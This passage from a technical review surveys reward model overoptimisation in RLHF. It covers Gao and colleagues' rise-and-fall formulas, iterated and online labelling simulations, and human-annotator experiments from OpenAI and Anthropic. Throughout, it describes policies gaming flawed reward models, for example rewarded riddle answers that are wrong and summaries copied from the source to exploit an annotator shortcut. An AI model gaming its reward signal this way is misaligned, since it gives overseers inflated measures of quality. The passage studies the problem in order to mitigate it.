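The theory predicts that a frozen reward model with blind spots can eventually make the policy worse, but not how soon, because that depends on how badly the reward model scores responses unlike its training data. Measuring this requires an experiment that continues training well past the policy's best point. Gao and colleagues ran the first careful experiment of this kind, with their gold model in place of people, and most later measurements follow their design.

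### Rise and fall against a gold model

They started with a 1.2-billion-parameter policy and 100,000 pairs labelled by the gold model, keeping 10,000 pairs for testing and 90,000 for training reward models. They optimised the policy against each reward model using either best-of-n sampling or PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Most runs had no KL penalty. No reward model received any further labels.

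They measured distance as d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Two formulas fit R(d), the gain in gold score over that policy:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d · (g − c · d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (g − c · ln d)

The constants g and c differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. The first governs the early climb, and the second determines how strongly the reward model's errors pull the score back down. (Gao and colleagues call them α and β, but their β has nothing to do with the KL penalty.)

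The best-of-n formula, chosen using data up to n = 1,000, also predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it must be wrong for very small movements. It was kept because the alternatives tested fitted or extrapolated less well. No satisfactory formula was found for the reward model's own score, so the formulas predict quality but not the gap between that score and quality.

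As in the theory, errors unrelated to quality only waste some of the optimisation. If these errors varied as much as quality does, half of the apparent gain would be real. Gao and colleagues therefore think such errors limit g, and they attribute the later decline, and so c, mostly to failures on unfamiliar responses.

One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A reward model with 12 million parameters picked "A sponge" from ten answers. From 100 answers, it picked one about a tornado, which it scored at 0.90, compared with 0.23 for the sponge. The gold model scored the tornado answer at −0.34 and the sponge at 0.48.

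### An example with made-up constants

Suppose g = 1 and c = 0.3 in the reinforcement learning formula. These values are illustrative, not measured. The last column uses c = 0.25, which represents a slightly better reward model.

| d | KL in nats | Gain, c = 0.3 | Gain, c = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 25 | 2.59 | 2.99 |
| 10.3 | 106 | 3.09 | 4.30 |
| 20 | 400 | 2.03 | 5.02 |
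| 28 | 786 | 0.00 | 4.67 |

With c = 0.3, the gold score peaks near d = 10.3, or about 106 nats, and the whole gain is gone near d = 28, or about 786 nats. The peak is broad. At 25 nats the policy already has 84% of the maximum gain, so stopping early loses little of that gain.

The gain peaks at d = e^(g/c − 1) and returns to zero at d = e^(g/c). Whatever the constants, the KL divergence at which it returns to zero is e², or about 7.4, times the KL divergence at the peak. The peak's position is very sensitive to c. Lowering c from 0.3 to 0.25 moves the peak from 106 to 403 nats. A modest improvement in the reward model therefore allows the policy to move much further, but a small error in estimating c leads to a large error in the stopping point.

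### Why rounds are the wrong unit

The formula does not include the number of rounds. For a given reward model and training method, quality depends on how far the policy has moved. The reward model's size and the number of labels it was trained on determine how far the policy can move before quality falls.

There is no general answer to how many rounds a set of labels will last, because the result also depends on how far each round moves the policy. Suppose two teams use the c = 0.3 reward model. One runs two rounds that each move the policy by d = 10, and the other runs twenty rounds of d = 0.5. If the distances add up, as they do in the idealised calculation for repeated rounds, the first team ends at d = 20 with a gain of 2.03 and the second at d = 10 with a gain of 3.09. If each team starts with 10,000 human labels and adds 100,000 synthetic ones per round, the second team ends with the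 better policy even though its human share is only 0.5%, against 4.8% for the first.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty did not change the gold score reached at a given divergence, so it had the same effect as stopping early. They warn that this may depend on the training settings. PPO also discourages each update from moving the policy far from a recent version. This seemed to cause less overoptimisation than the explicit penalty, but they did not know why.

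The number of rounds would matter if each round came with new human labels. Gao and colleagues calculated from their formula that using a new reward model for each of k equal stretches raises the final gain by c · d · ln k. In the example, one reward model used over a distance of 20 gives a gain of 2.0, while four reward models, each used over a distance of 5, give a total gain of 10.3. The calculation assumes that every new reward model has the same constants and that distances add up. Gao and colleagues tested neither assumption, but *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) describes a later simulation of the repeated process.

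### More labels or a larger reward model

When Gao and colleagues used reinforcement learning with larger reward models, g hardly changed but c fell smoothly. The peak was higher and further from the starting policy, as in the table's last column.

More labels also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation, although the constants followed a less regular trend. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing, and optimising against them gained little. Guessing gives a loss of 0.693. Averaged over model sizes, the loss was 0.686 with 2,000 labels and 0.655 with 8,000. Four passes over the same 2,000 labels lowered it only to 0.684 and left the gold score unchanged, so repeating old labels helped much less than adding new ones. Repetition may even do harm, as *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) reports that reward models get worse after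 one pass through the data.

Gao and colleagues left open how the safe distance grows with the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive an upper limit on the gain:

gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min(KL, ln(1 + 2pM)))

Here M is the number of comparisons, σ is the standard deviation of the gold scores, and p is the fraction of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and, in this model, give no information about any others, so a policy can do no better than pick the best relevant response among those. The best of m draws from a normal distribution is at most about √(2 ln m) standard deviations above the mean. The KL term comes from a similar argument about how much a policy can gain by moving a given distance.

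If p = 1, 10,000 comparisons support 9.9 nats of useful movement and 100,000 support 12.2. Ten times as many labels raise the maximum gain by only 11%. Both figures are far below the 106 nats in the example, but reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than this study's methods to achieve the same improvement.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each reward model, they found the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 responses, or about 8 nats. With noiseless labels, a linear fit in √(ln M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation in that peak. A linear fit in ln M did almost as well for the smallest reward model, so the exact form is uncertain. The diminishing returns are clear, though, and they persisted when random noise flipped a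 third of the labels.

The smooth curve fitted the data from 600 comparisons upward, so the 2,000-label threshold may apply only to the older models. The theory also assumes that nobody uses information about quality to choose which responses to compare. That assumption is reasonable for labels collected once, on the starting policy's responses. A refresh breaks it by collecting labels on responses that training has already favoured. A refresh could therefore help much more than the same number of extra labels at the start.

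### Training on the labels directly

Direct preference optimisation and similar methods train the policy directly on the labelled pairs, without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested three such methods on a Reddit summarisation dataset, using models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and seven penalty strengths. GPT-4 judged whether the models' summaries were better than those in the dataset.

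Training only on human-labelled pairs does not prevent overoptimisation. The win rates of policies trained this way rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Runs with weak penalties peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data.

This happens because, as with reward models, the labels leave most of the policy's behaviour undetermined. Suppose two annotators disagree about which of two responses is better, and nobody has labelled a third. A policy that gives each of the first two half the time fits the labels as well as possible. So does a policy that almost always gives the third, as long as it gives the other two equally often. In a small artificial task, Rafailov and colleagues found that all three methods shifted probability onto responses that were not in the data.

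The 1-billion-parameter model overoptimised almost immediately, while the largest overoptimised much less. This is consistent with the benefit of larger reward models, because in these methods the policy also acts as its own reward model. The largest model trained with IPO, a method that targets a fixed margin between the two responses instead of an ever-growing one, showed little or no decline. Correcting for answer length didn't remove the overoptimisation. Within each model size, the policy's accuracy at ranking labelled pairs did little to predict its win rate.

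Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well as the formula. The results therefore support a rise and fall in win rate more than they support the formula's logarithmic term. The formula and the quadratic in d would give different predictions far beyond the peak.

### Newer models

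Most later tests have found the same shape, but with peaks at very different distances. *APLOT* (2025) tests 8-billion-parameter reward models, trained on 40,000 pairs, against a 27-billion-parameter gold model on unfamiliar prompts. With several of them, the quality of the chosen responses levelled off or declined beyond 2 nats, the distance reached by picking the best of only 19 responses. With the reward model trained by the paper's own method, quality kept improving up to 5 nats, or the best of about 400. A reward model's size alone doesn't determine the safe distance. *RePO* (2025) studies a method that has no reference policy to measure KL divergence from. The old formula still fitted GPT-4 win rates when the researchers replaced distance with the average margin between preferred and rejected responses.

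The same thing happens when the fixed judge grades answers against written criteria. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a policy's gold score on unfamiliar medical questions peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

Raychev and colleagues come closest to the pipeline at issue because their frozen judges labelled new responses throughout training. During the fall from 803 to 501 points described earlier, the policy's rating from its own judge rose by 163. But the six best runs all peaked at step 420 or later, out of about 460. A team that stopped training there would have seen improvement almost throughout, and nobody knows when performance would have started to fall.

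Larger judges helped here too, even when they were larger than the policy. For judges that give only a verdict, each doubling in size was associated with a gold rating about 136 points higher, enough to win 69% of comparisons according to the gold model. Weakening the penalty within the tested range also improved the gold rating. The researchers fitted some early curves in KL divergence but do not rely on them, because they could not fully trace how their stored KL figures were processed. The rise and fall therefore also appears in newer models, but these results don't provide current values for g and c in reinforcement learning.

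The evidence on policy size is mixed. Gao and colleagues found that policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited a weak judge at similar rates, and that the final versions scored at most 1.81% below the best ones. But when Raychev and colleagues used a judge that reasons before its verdict, their 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130, the 4-billion one around step 320 and the smaller ones near the end. Perhaps the larger policy peaked earlier only because it moved faster, although in Gao and colleagues' experiments the larger policy moved more slowly.

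### KL divergence is a rough measure of shift

KL divergence measures how much a policy has changed, whether or not the change matters to the reward model. Suppose the starting policy begins 1% of its answers with "Sure", and training makes it begin every answer that way. If nothing else changes, the policy has moved 4.6 nats and its answers are about as good as before. Now suppose training instead raises the probability of one terrible answer from one in ten trillion to one in a hundred. The policy has then moved only about 0.24 nats.

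The divergence also adds up over the tokens of a response, so a budget that suits short summaries may not suit long stories. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the reward model's score instead of KL divergence, best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. Developers can track the reward model's score without new labels, but they can't tell from it where the gold score peaks.

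### When the gold model is wrong too

In the riddle example, the answer the reward model scored highest out of 30,000 was about a pothole that lets water through and damages passing vehicles. The gold model gave it 0.55, compared with 0.48 for the sponge. A person would surely have preferred the sponge, but a graph of gold scores would show this failure as an improvement.

Gao and colleagues warn that reward models may often share mistakes like this. If they do, simulated policies will seem able to move further than they safely can. Aouad and colleagues used different model families for the gold model and the reward models, which should reduce the number of shared mistakes but may not eliminate them.

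Raychev and colleagues used models from one family throughout. In one of their highly rated runs, 94% of the policy's stories at its peak began with the same line, which would bother someone who read twenty of them but might not bother someone who read only two. They also asked a larger model from the same family to compare stories from policies trained with the two kinds of judge. The gold model had rated the stories from policies trained with verdict-only judges well ahead, but the larger model preferred them in just 42 of 80 comparisons.

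## Simulations with new labels: periodic and continuous collection compared

Simulations with repeated labelling can test Gao and colleagues' prediction that a policy gains far more from several reward models in succession than from one. A gold model still provides labels in place of people, but it also labels responses from later versions of the policy.

### Four rounds with new labels in each

The most direct test is in Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi's *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. Their initial policy was a 410-million-parameter model fine-tuned on example answers. In each of four rounds, the latest policy generated two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled the better response in each pair. The researchers trained a new reward model, with 70 or 160 million parameters, on these labels and then optimised a policy against it for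 6,000 steps of PPO. They ran most configurations with eight random seeds.

The KL penalty hardly restrained the policy. At a KL divergence of 200 nats, it reduced the reward by only 0.02 points, so training could continue well past the point where a cautious developer would stop.

In the safest configuration, every round started from the original fine-tuned model and trained it for the same number of steps, so only the reward model differed between rounds. Round 1 is a small version of a frozen pipeline, because its reward model had learned only from the original fine-tuned model's responses.

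With that first reward model, the gold score fell below zero once the policy moved more than about 200 nats. After three refreshes, the gold score stayed positive at the same distances. The gap between the reward model's score and the gold score narrowed from round to round. Most of the gain came by the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth in every configuration.

Average scores can hide a few badly overrated responses, so Wolf and colleagues also rescaled both models' scores to the same mean and spread and compared the whole distributions. The two distributions diverged again in every round once the policy had moved far enough, and they did so fastest in round 1.

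Repeated refreshing also may not settle on a stable reward model. Wolf and colleagues, borrowing a definition from research on models that change their own future data, call a reward model stable if retraining it on the outputs it led to would produce the same reward model. A known theorem guarantees steady progress towards a stable reward model, but only if a small change in the reward model causes a small change in the policy's responses. Reinforcement learning doesn't generally satisfy that condition, and in the three-response example a tiny change in C's score reversed the outcome.

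### Newer labels or more labels

Pooling all the labels collected so far gave the best results, but by round 4 it also gave the reward model four times as many labels as in round 1. Wolf and colleagues tried other ways of choosing the training labels, which help to separate the effect of the labels' age from the effect of their number.

| Labels used to train the reward model | Number | Policies that wrote the responses | Gold score |
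|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 only | 1,000 | Starting policy | Negative beyond about 200 nats |
| Round 4 only | 1,000 | Round 3 policy | Stayed positive |
| Sample from all four rounds | 1,000 | All four | Stayed positive, slightly better than round 4 only |
| All four rounds pooled | 4,000 | All four | Best, especially between 50 and 200 nats |

The first two rows have the same number of labels, but only the reward model with newer labels avoided the collapse, so the age of the labels mattered. The last two rows have the same mixture of old and new labels, and the larger set gave better results, so the number of labels mattered too. The evidence on age is weaker, because limited computing power allowed only four runs of the configuration with just the latest labels.

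Pooling probably has another advantage when the policy restarts. The new policy starts by writing responses like those in the first batch, and only later writes responses like those in the last. The latest labels mainly cover these later responses, so pooling adds labels for the earlier ones.

The levelling off after round 3 may be partly due to the fixed batch size, since 1,000 new labels double the pooled set in round 2 but enlarge it by only a third in round 4. The sets were also very small, so some of the improvement may come from crossing Gao and colleagues' threshold of about 2,000 comparisons, which most real projects pass with their first batch.

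Developers could also keep the old reward models instead of the old labels. With the smaller reward models, averaging the scores of all the models so far did about as well as using the newest model alone, and so did averaging their parameters. Pooling the labels did better than either kind of averaging. With 160-million-parameter reward models, averaging the scores came close to pooling the labels by round 4, as did the more cautious method of using the lowest score from any of the models.

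A team can't tell from these runs whether to buy 4,000 labels in four instalments or all at the start, because no run had 4,000 labels on the starting policy's responses. *D2PO* (Singhal, Lambert and colleagues, 2024) made that kind of comparison on several artificial tasks. In one, a small policy writes about 50 words and earns a point for each of 30 common words it includes, so a program can calculate the true score exactly.

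On this task, the frozen and refreshed pipelines each used 5,600 gold labels and 64,000 synthetic ones. If the gold labels stand for human ones, human labels made up 8% of the total in both pipelines. The frozen pipeline used all its gold labels before policy training began. The refreshed pipeline used 1,600 at the start and 4,000 during training, updating its reward model with each new set. The refreshed pipeline still reached a much higher true score, and refreshing had a similar advantage on the other artificial tasks.

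Singhal and colleagues also tracked how often the reward model agreed with the true score on pairs of the current policy's responses. Even with 50,000 labels, a frozen reward model's agreement fell to about 50% at some points, which is no better than guessing. The decline was worst on the word task and on arithmetic. The refreshed reward model had roughly a tenth as many labels, yet its agreement stayed above chance and sometimes improved. A reward model that has learned from texts with one or two of the 30 words has little basis for comparing a text with fifteen to one with sixteen.

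In a more realistic chat setting, refreshing still raised accuracy early in training, but by less than in the artificial tasks. Those tasks reward behaviour that the starting policy rarely shows, so the old labels probably lose relevance faster than they would when a developer is only trying to improve a good assistant slightly.

### Restarting the policy

A refresh replaces the reward model but leaves the policy unchanged. Wolf and colleagues tested whether training with a better reward model can repair a policy damaged by an earlier reward model.

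The simulations compared starting each round from the original fine-tuned model, from the previous round's final policy, or from a weighted average of the previous round's initial and final parameters. The last two options keep earlier progress. In both, the KL penalty was measured from the policy at the start of the current round, which lets the policy drift further with every round, as the theory predicts.

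Restarting the policy was the safest choice. Policies that simply continued training overoptimised again in round 2, and their mean gold score stayed at or below zero in rounds 3 and 4. With labels chosen in the same way but the policy restarted, results improved in every round. Averaging the parameters steadily improved results overall, but it did not fix the runs that had overoptimised most. It worked better with the larger reward model, probably in part because those policies had overoptimised less to begin with.

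Wolf and colleagues link the failure to falling entropy, which means that after long optimisation the policy gives much the same answer every time. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce responses that the policy produces, so a reward model that would score a good answer correctly doesn't help if the policy never produces that answer.

Labels on such a policy's outputs are also less informative. *PILAF* (2025), a paper on how to choose pairs for labelling, gives a formula in which the information in a label is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the annotator prefers the first response. The information also grows with the square of how differently the two responses' rewards depend on the reward model's parameters. Two good but different answers therefore make a useful pair, but a label on two identical answers teaches the reward model nothing, even though p is 1/2.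 If a policy gives the same bad answer 99% of the time, about 98% of the pairs compare that answer with itself.

Real training would recover more slowly than the calculation for the three-response example suggests, because the formula updates the probability of every response directly, however rarely the policy produces it.

An experiment in *PILAF* with an 8-billion-parameter policy supports the same conclusion. The policy started overfitted to a fixed set of old pairs, then received new labels from a simulated annotator at every step. With ordinary sampling, it moved quickly away from the reference policy while its gold score rose more and more slowly.

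The paper's own method changes which pairs the annotator sees. In half the pairs, both responses come from the current policy. In the other half, one response comes from a version of the policy pushed 10% further in the direction training has moved it, and the other from a version pulled 10% back towards the reference. Training was unstable at first, but the policy ended with a higher gold score and a much smaller KL divergence. In this case, the damaged policy recovered without a restart, but new labels on its ordinary outputs were not enough.

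Restarting discards the previous round's policy training, so each new policy can improve only as much as a single round allows. Wolf and colleagues suspect that averaging the parameters might match or overtake restarting if the process ran for more rounds.

### A new batch for every update

Continuous collection deals with the problem by giving the policy little time to go wrong between refreshes. Asghari and colleagues tested it on a policy with about 9 billion parameters from Google's Gemma family. Their simulated annotator was a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger language model. They used 200,000 training prompts, with one label for each. They judged the policy by its win rate, the average probability that the annotator would prefer its answer to the original model's on 1,000 new prompts.

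The simulations compared offline, periodic and online RLHF with a fourth algorithm, information-directed exploration. Like online RLHF, it updates the language model and the reward model after every batch of labels, but it also chooses the response pairs whose labels should improve the reward model most.

Periodic RLHF pools the labels and restarts the policy from its original parameters, the two choices that worked best for Wolf and colleagues. Asghari and colleagues note that shorter periods bring larger improvements but require more training runs from scratch. Online RLHF doesn't need these extra runs because it never restarts. Its policy makes two updates for every 64 labels, compared with 6,000 PPO steps between refreshes in Wolf and colleagues' simulation, so it has much less opportunity to exploit an outdated reward model.

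Retraining time also depends on the kind of reward model. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) used a small network on top of a language model's embeddings, which are its numerical summaries of text. This network could be retrained on 10,000 labels in a few minutes, far less time than annotators would need to produce them. The paper therefore recommends small batches and frequent retraining.

New labels in every batch did not prevent training from collapsing. Asghari and colleagues report that earlier continuous algorithms improved for a while and then "tanked". Lowering the learning rate delayed the collapse, and going back to an earlier version of the policy avoided its effects, but both gave worse results than the fix the team eventually adopted.

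That fix adds a small constant, which they call an affirmative nudge, to each response's training signal. Without the nudge, the signal is the reward model's probability that the response would beat its rival, minus one half. If that probability is 0.7 for the better response, its signal is +0.2 and the other's is −0.2. An illustrative nudge of 0.05 changes these to +0.25 and −0.15, which strengthens the upward push and weakens the downward one. One plausible reason this helps is that pushing a response down moves probability onto other responses, including some that the annotator has never compared.

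### The source of the tenfold saving

In the main result, information-directed exploration needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the win rate that offline RLHF reached with 200,000. The method combines continuous collection with a careful choice of pairs, so the result does not measure the effect of refreshing the labels alone.

For each prompt, the policy generates 16 responses. The reward model has 100 additional small networks, each of which predicts the annotator's choice for every possible pair of responses. The networks start from different random parameters, so their predictions tend to differ where the labels so far provide little guidance. The algorithm selects the pair whose predictions vary most for the annotator to label.

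Suppose three networks each predict a 50% chance that the annotator will prefer response A to response B. Because their predictions are the same, another label would probably improve them little. If they instead predict 10%, 50% and 90%, at least two must be wrong, and a label would help to show which. In one of Asghari and colleagues' examples, the task is to classify a comment about water intake as positive or negative. The least useful pair of responses to label was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most useful was "positive" and "Neutral".

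Periodic RLHF could not have helped at 20,000 labels, because its first refresh comes after 25,600 labels and until then it collects the same data as offline RLHF. With more labels, all three alternatives did much better than offline RLHF, and information-directed exploration did best. According to the newsletter *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, periodic and plain online RLHF helped but did not match information-directed exploration.

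The four algorithms can be compared at equal label counts, but they differ in more than their schedules. The two continuous algorithms use the nudge and also train on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses out of 16, while offline RLHF uses random pairs. Another difference favours offline RLHF. Asghari and colleagues saved its policy at regular intervals and kept the version with the best win rate, as judged by the simulated annotator on a set of test prompts. A real team that had stopped paying for human judgements could not choose its stopping point this way.

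Other work suggests that choosing pairs well helps even when there is no drift to correct. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) found that a reward model could reach high performance with far fewer queries if they were chosen well. The language model stayed fixed throughout, so the benefit could not have come from keeping up with a changing policy. Some of the tenfold reduction in queries would probably remain if the language model were fixed.

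However, some ways of choosing pairs help little or not at all. Singhal and colleagues generally found little difference between picking the pairs with the closest scores and picking at random. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, tested several methods on summarisation policies with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. One existing method needed far fewer labels than ordinary continuous collection at the smallest size but had almost no advantage at the largest. Their own method uses disagreement among several reward models, as Asghari and colleagues' does, and it helped at all three sizes.

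Liu and colleagues also compared continuous collection without any selection against a single collection at the start. With the same number of labels, continuous collection did better at every model size and with each of three training methods. This comes closer to testing the effect of refreshing labels alone, but the policies in the single-collection runs learned directly from the fixed pairs and never trained on their own new responses. Training on new responses matters even when nobody labels them, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of new labels.

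Tang, Guo and colleagues measured that effect separately in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024). They gave two methods the same labelled pairs. The first trained the policy directly on the pairs. The second trained a preference model on them, then used it to rank new responses from the current policy. The second method reached a higher peak on all four datasets without more gold labels, although both methods eventually overoptimised. Tang and colleagues call the second method "online", so an advantage for "online" training in this literature is not always evidence for refreshing the labels.

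Asghari and colleagues' comparison does not have this flaw, because even offline RLHF trains on new responses throughout. In Singhal and colleagues' word task, the frozen pipeline also used its reward model to label new responses. The word task is therefore better evidence for refreshing than Liu and colleagues' comparison, even though it is less realistic.

### The thousandfold projection

Asghari and colleagues project that with a million labels, information-directed exploration would match offline RLHF with a billion. That would be a 1,000-fold saving, but it is an extrapolation from this formula for the win rate w after n labels:

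w(n) = 1 − 0.5 · (n/a)^(−b)

The constants a and b were fitted separately for each algorithm. The win rate is 50% at n = a, and b determines how quickly it approaches 100% as n increases further.

If information-directed exploration has the larger b, its advantage grows with the number of labels. A tenfold saving at 20,000 labels and a thousandfold saving at a million imply that its b is about 2.2 times that of offline RLHF. The projection is very sensitive to this ratio. If the ratio were 1.8, the saving at a million labels would be about 230-fold instead of a thousandfold.

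The billion-label figure for offline RLHF is also 5,000 times the number of training prompts in the experiment. The formula assumes that the win rate keeps rising over that whole range, and it doesn't account for overoptimisation or for a limit on the benefit of more labels. The tenfold saving is much more reliable because it comes from observed win rates.

### When the gold model becomes the target

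Refreshing the labels also changes the gold model's role in a simulation. If it labels responses only at the start, it has no further influence on training and can serve as a separate check. When labelling is repeated, its new labels keep correcting the reward model's scores for whatever the policy has just learned to do, so the policy moves closer to optimising the gold model itself.

Suppose the gold model overrates confident answers. A frozen reward model learns this preference only roughly, from the examples in the first batch. A refreshed one learns it more precisely, because it gets new gold labels as the policy's answers become more confident. Training against it then raises the gold score by more than the answers improve. Simulations could therefore exaggerate the benefit of refreshing even if they estimate the harm from a frozen reward model fairly well.

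Evaluation by a different judge can help show whether gains extend beyond the model that supplied the labels. Singhal and colleagues tested their chat policies on a separate benchmark and found no strong, consistent relation between its results and the gold rewards. The benchmark scores did not fall as they would expect after overoptimisation, but refreshing did not reliably raise them either. In Asghari and colleagues' simulation, the same model supplied the labels and decided the win rates. Their tenfold saving in labels therefore applies to win rates judged by that model, and real annotators might see a smaller improvement.

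## Experiments with human annotators: one collection against repeated collection

Few experiments have collected labels from people instead of a gold model, and the main ones date from 2019 to 2022, when language models were much weaker than they are now. Their results broadly agree with the simulations, but each experiment also changed something besides when the labels were collected.

### Collecting labels during training

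Ziegler and colleagues made the first comparison, using a model with 774 million parameters. In two tasks, the model continued fiction in either a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style. In the other two, it summarised Reddit posts or news articles. For each task, they trained one policy with labels on the original model's outputs only, and another with labels collected as the policy changed. Three quarters of the labels collected during training came in its first half. Annotators then compared the two policies' outputs on 1,024 texts, and a majority of three people decided each comparison.

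| Task | Labels for each policy | Preferred repeated collection | Preferred single collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful fiction | 5,000 | 50% | 50% |
| Descriptive fiction | 5,000 | 52% | 48% |
| Reddit summaries | 60,000 | 64% | 36% |
| News summaries | 60,000 | 65% | 35% |

(The paper's introduction gives the Reddit figure as 71%, but the detailed results have 64%.)

Repeated collection made no real difference on the style tasks. The continuations were only 24 tokens long, and the researchers adjusted the KL penalty to keep the policies at 6 or 10 nats, so the policies may never have moved far enough for the first labels to become outdated. The tasks also needed little data, since policies trained on 5,000 labels did about as well as those trained on 20,000.

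The advantage for summaries is less certain than it appears in the table. With 1,024 texts, sampling error is only about three percentage points, but each policy came from a single training run, and Ziegler and colleagues warn that runs vary considerably. In the same comparisons, two Reddit policies were trained with repeated collection, and the one trained on 30,000 labels beat the one trained on 60,000 by 60% to 40%. Doubling the labels shouldn't make a policy worse, so luck in training can apparently shift a result by ten points. For summaries, the researchers also fixed the strength of the KL penalty rather than the divergence itself, so the policies being compared may have ended at different distances from the original model. The gap is nearly the same on two tasks, which makes chance a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out.

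When OpenAI announced the work, it said the summarisation tasks needed labels collected during training. Yet the resulting policies mostly copied from the source. With 60,000 labels and repeated collection, 71% of the sentences in Reddit summaries and 98% in news summaries were whole sentences taken from the original text. Annotators preferred these summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit and 84% for news. The researchers had wanted real summaries, and they suspected that annotators were using copying as a quick check for accuracy. Repeated collection had made the policy follow the annotators' current judgement more closely, including this shortcut.

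Collecting labels continuously also made such problems harder to catch. The labelling company checked its workers by mixing in questions with known answers, all drawn from the original model's outputs. As the policy changed, these questions began to look different from the real ones. By the time the company identified a careless worker, the reward model might already have been trained on that person's labels. Ziegler and colleagues recommended collecting labels in periodic batches instead and keeping the reward model frozen between batches.

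### Optimising too far against one reward model

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) adopted this plan in OpenAI's next project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They sent annotators large batches of Reddit summaries and retrained the reward model on all the labels collected so far. They trained four generations of the reward model, on about 11,000, 42,000, 47,000 and 65,000 comparisons.

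The project shows that collecting labels in batches is workable, but it doesn't measure the benefit of refreshing them. The researchers kept no frozen pipeline for comparison, and later generations also had better training settings and cleaner data. They chose which policies to sample from as they went. Even in the last generation, only about 23% of the comparisons included a summary from a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Most of the others compared summaries written by people or by models trained to imitate them.

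Quality control improved. On a sample of pairs, annotators agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Most batches included comparisons between the same two sources, a model trained by imitation and the human-written summaries, to check whether annotators' standards were changing. The share of annotators preferring each source stayed roughly constant.

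Stiennon and colleagues also ran the clearest human test of overoptimisation. They trained a series of policies against their third reward model, which had 1.3 billion parameters, weakening the KL penalty each time. Only the strength of optimisation varied between policies. Annotators then compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones.

A little optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, people liked the summaries less, even as the reward model predicted they would like them more. Eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. The researchers published samples from a policy that had moved 250 nats, while their final policies had moved 14 to 18 nats.

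Each of these policies was trained for only one round, but the result is also relevant to repeated rounds. In the idealised theory, ten rounds that each reset the reference policy are equivalent to one round with a tenth of the penalty. A series of weaker penalties is therefore a reasonable substitute for a series of rounds against a frozen reward model. This reward model's training data contained very little of what such training produces. Only about 2,600 of its 47,000 comparisons included a summary from a policy trained by reinforcement learning, and that policy had moved only 1.8 nats from its starting point.

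Human judgements also support a pattern from Gao and colleagues' simulations. At the same average reward, annotators rated summaries from best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning about equally good, although the reinforcement-learning policies had moved further in KL divergence.

### Better outputs are harder to compare

Stiennon and colleagues measured how often their final 6.7-billion-parameter reward model agreed with annotators on pairs of summaries from the same policy. They also measured how often two annotators agreed with each other.

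| Source of both summaries | Reward model and annotator agree | Two annotators agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3-billion-parameter model, imitation only | 70.8% | 68.6% |
| 6.7-billion-parameter model, imitation only | 69.7% | 70.8% |
| 6.7-billion-parameter model after reinforcement learning | 62.3% | 60.4% |

The reward model's agreement with people fell by more than seven points on the outputs of the policy trained by reinforcement learning. Reuse is supposed to cause this kind of drop, but this reward model already had labels from several batches. The annotators' agreement with each other fell too, though the size of that fall is uncertain because the last figure in the table has a standard error of about six points. Still, much of the reward model's apparent decline may reflect pairs of summaries that were closer in quality. A team that tracks accuracy on current outputs needs to have two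 people judge some of the same pairs, or it may blame the reward model for disagreements between people.

### Weekly refreshes at Anthropic

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) used repeated collection on a general assistant with 52 billion parameters. Crowdworkers chatted with it about whatever they liked and, at each turn, chose the more helpful of two replies.

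The project collected three sets of helpfulness comparisons. The first contained 44,000 comparisons of replies from an initial model without reinforcement learning. The second contained 52,000 comparisons of replies that a reward model picked, usually from 16 candidates. The third contained 22,000 comparisons of replies from a succession of policies trained by reinforcement learning, which the researchers updated roughly once a week for about five weeks. For each update, they pooled the new labels with the old ones and trained new reward models and policies from scratch. They also gave crowdworkers several versions of the policy at once, because reinforcement learning tends to make a single policy's answers less varied.

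Bai and colleagues had found that reward models trained only on helpfulness labels were well calibrated on ordinary replies, meaning that people chose the higher-scoring reply about as often as the scores predicted. But their reward models were less accurate when both replies scored highly. Bai and colleagues offer three reasons for this: good replies are harder to tell apart, the labels included few of them, and their scores are close together. Collecting new labels directly addresses only the shortage of examples.

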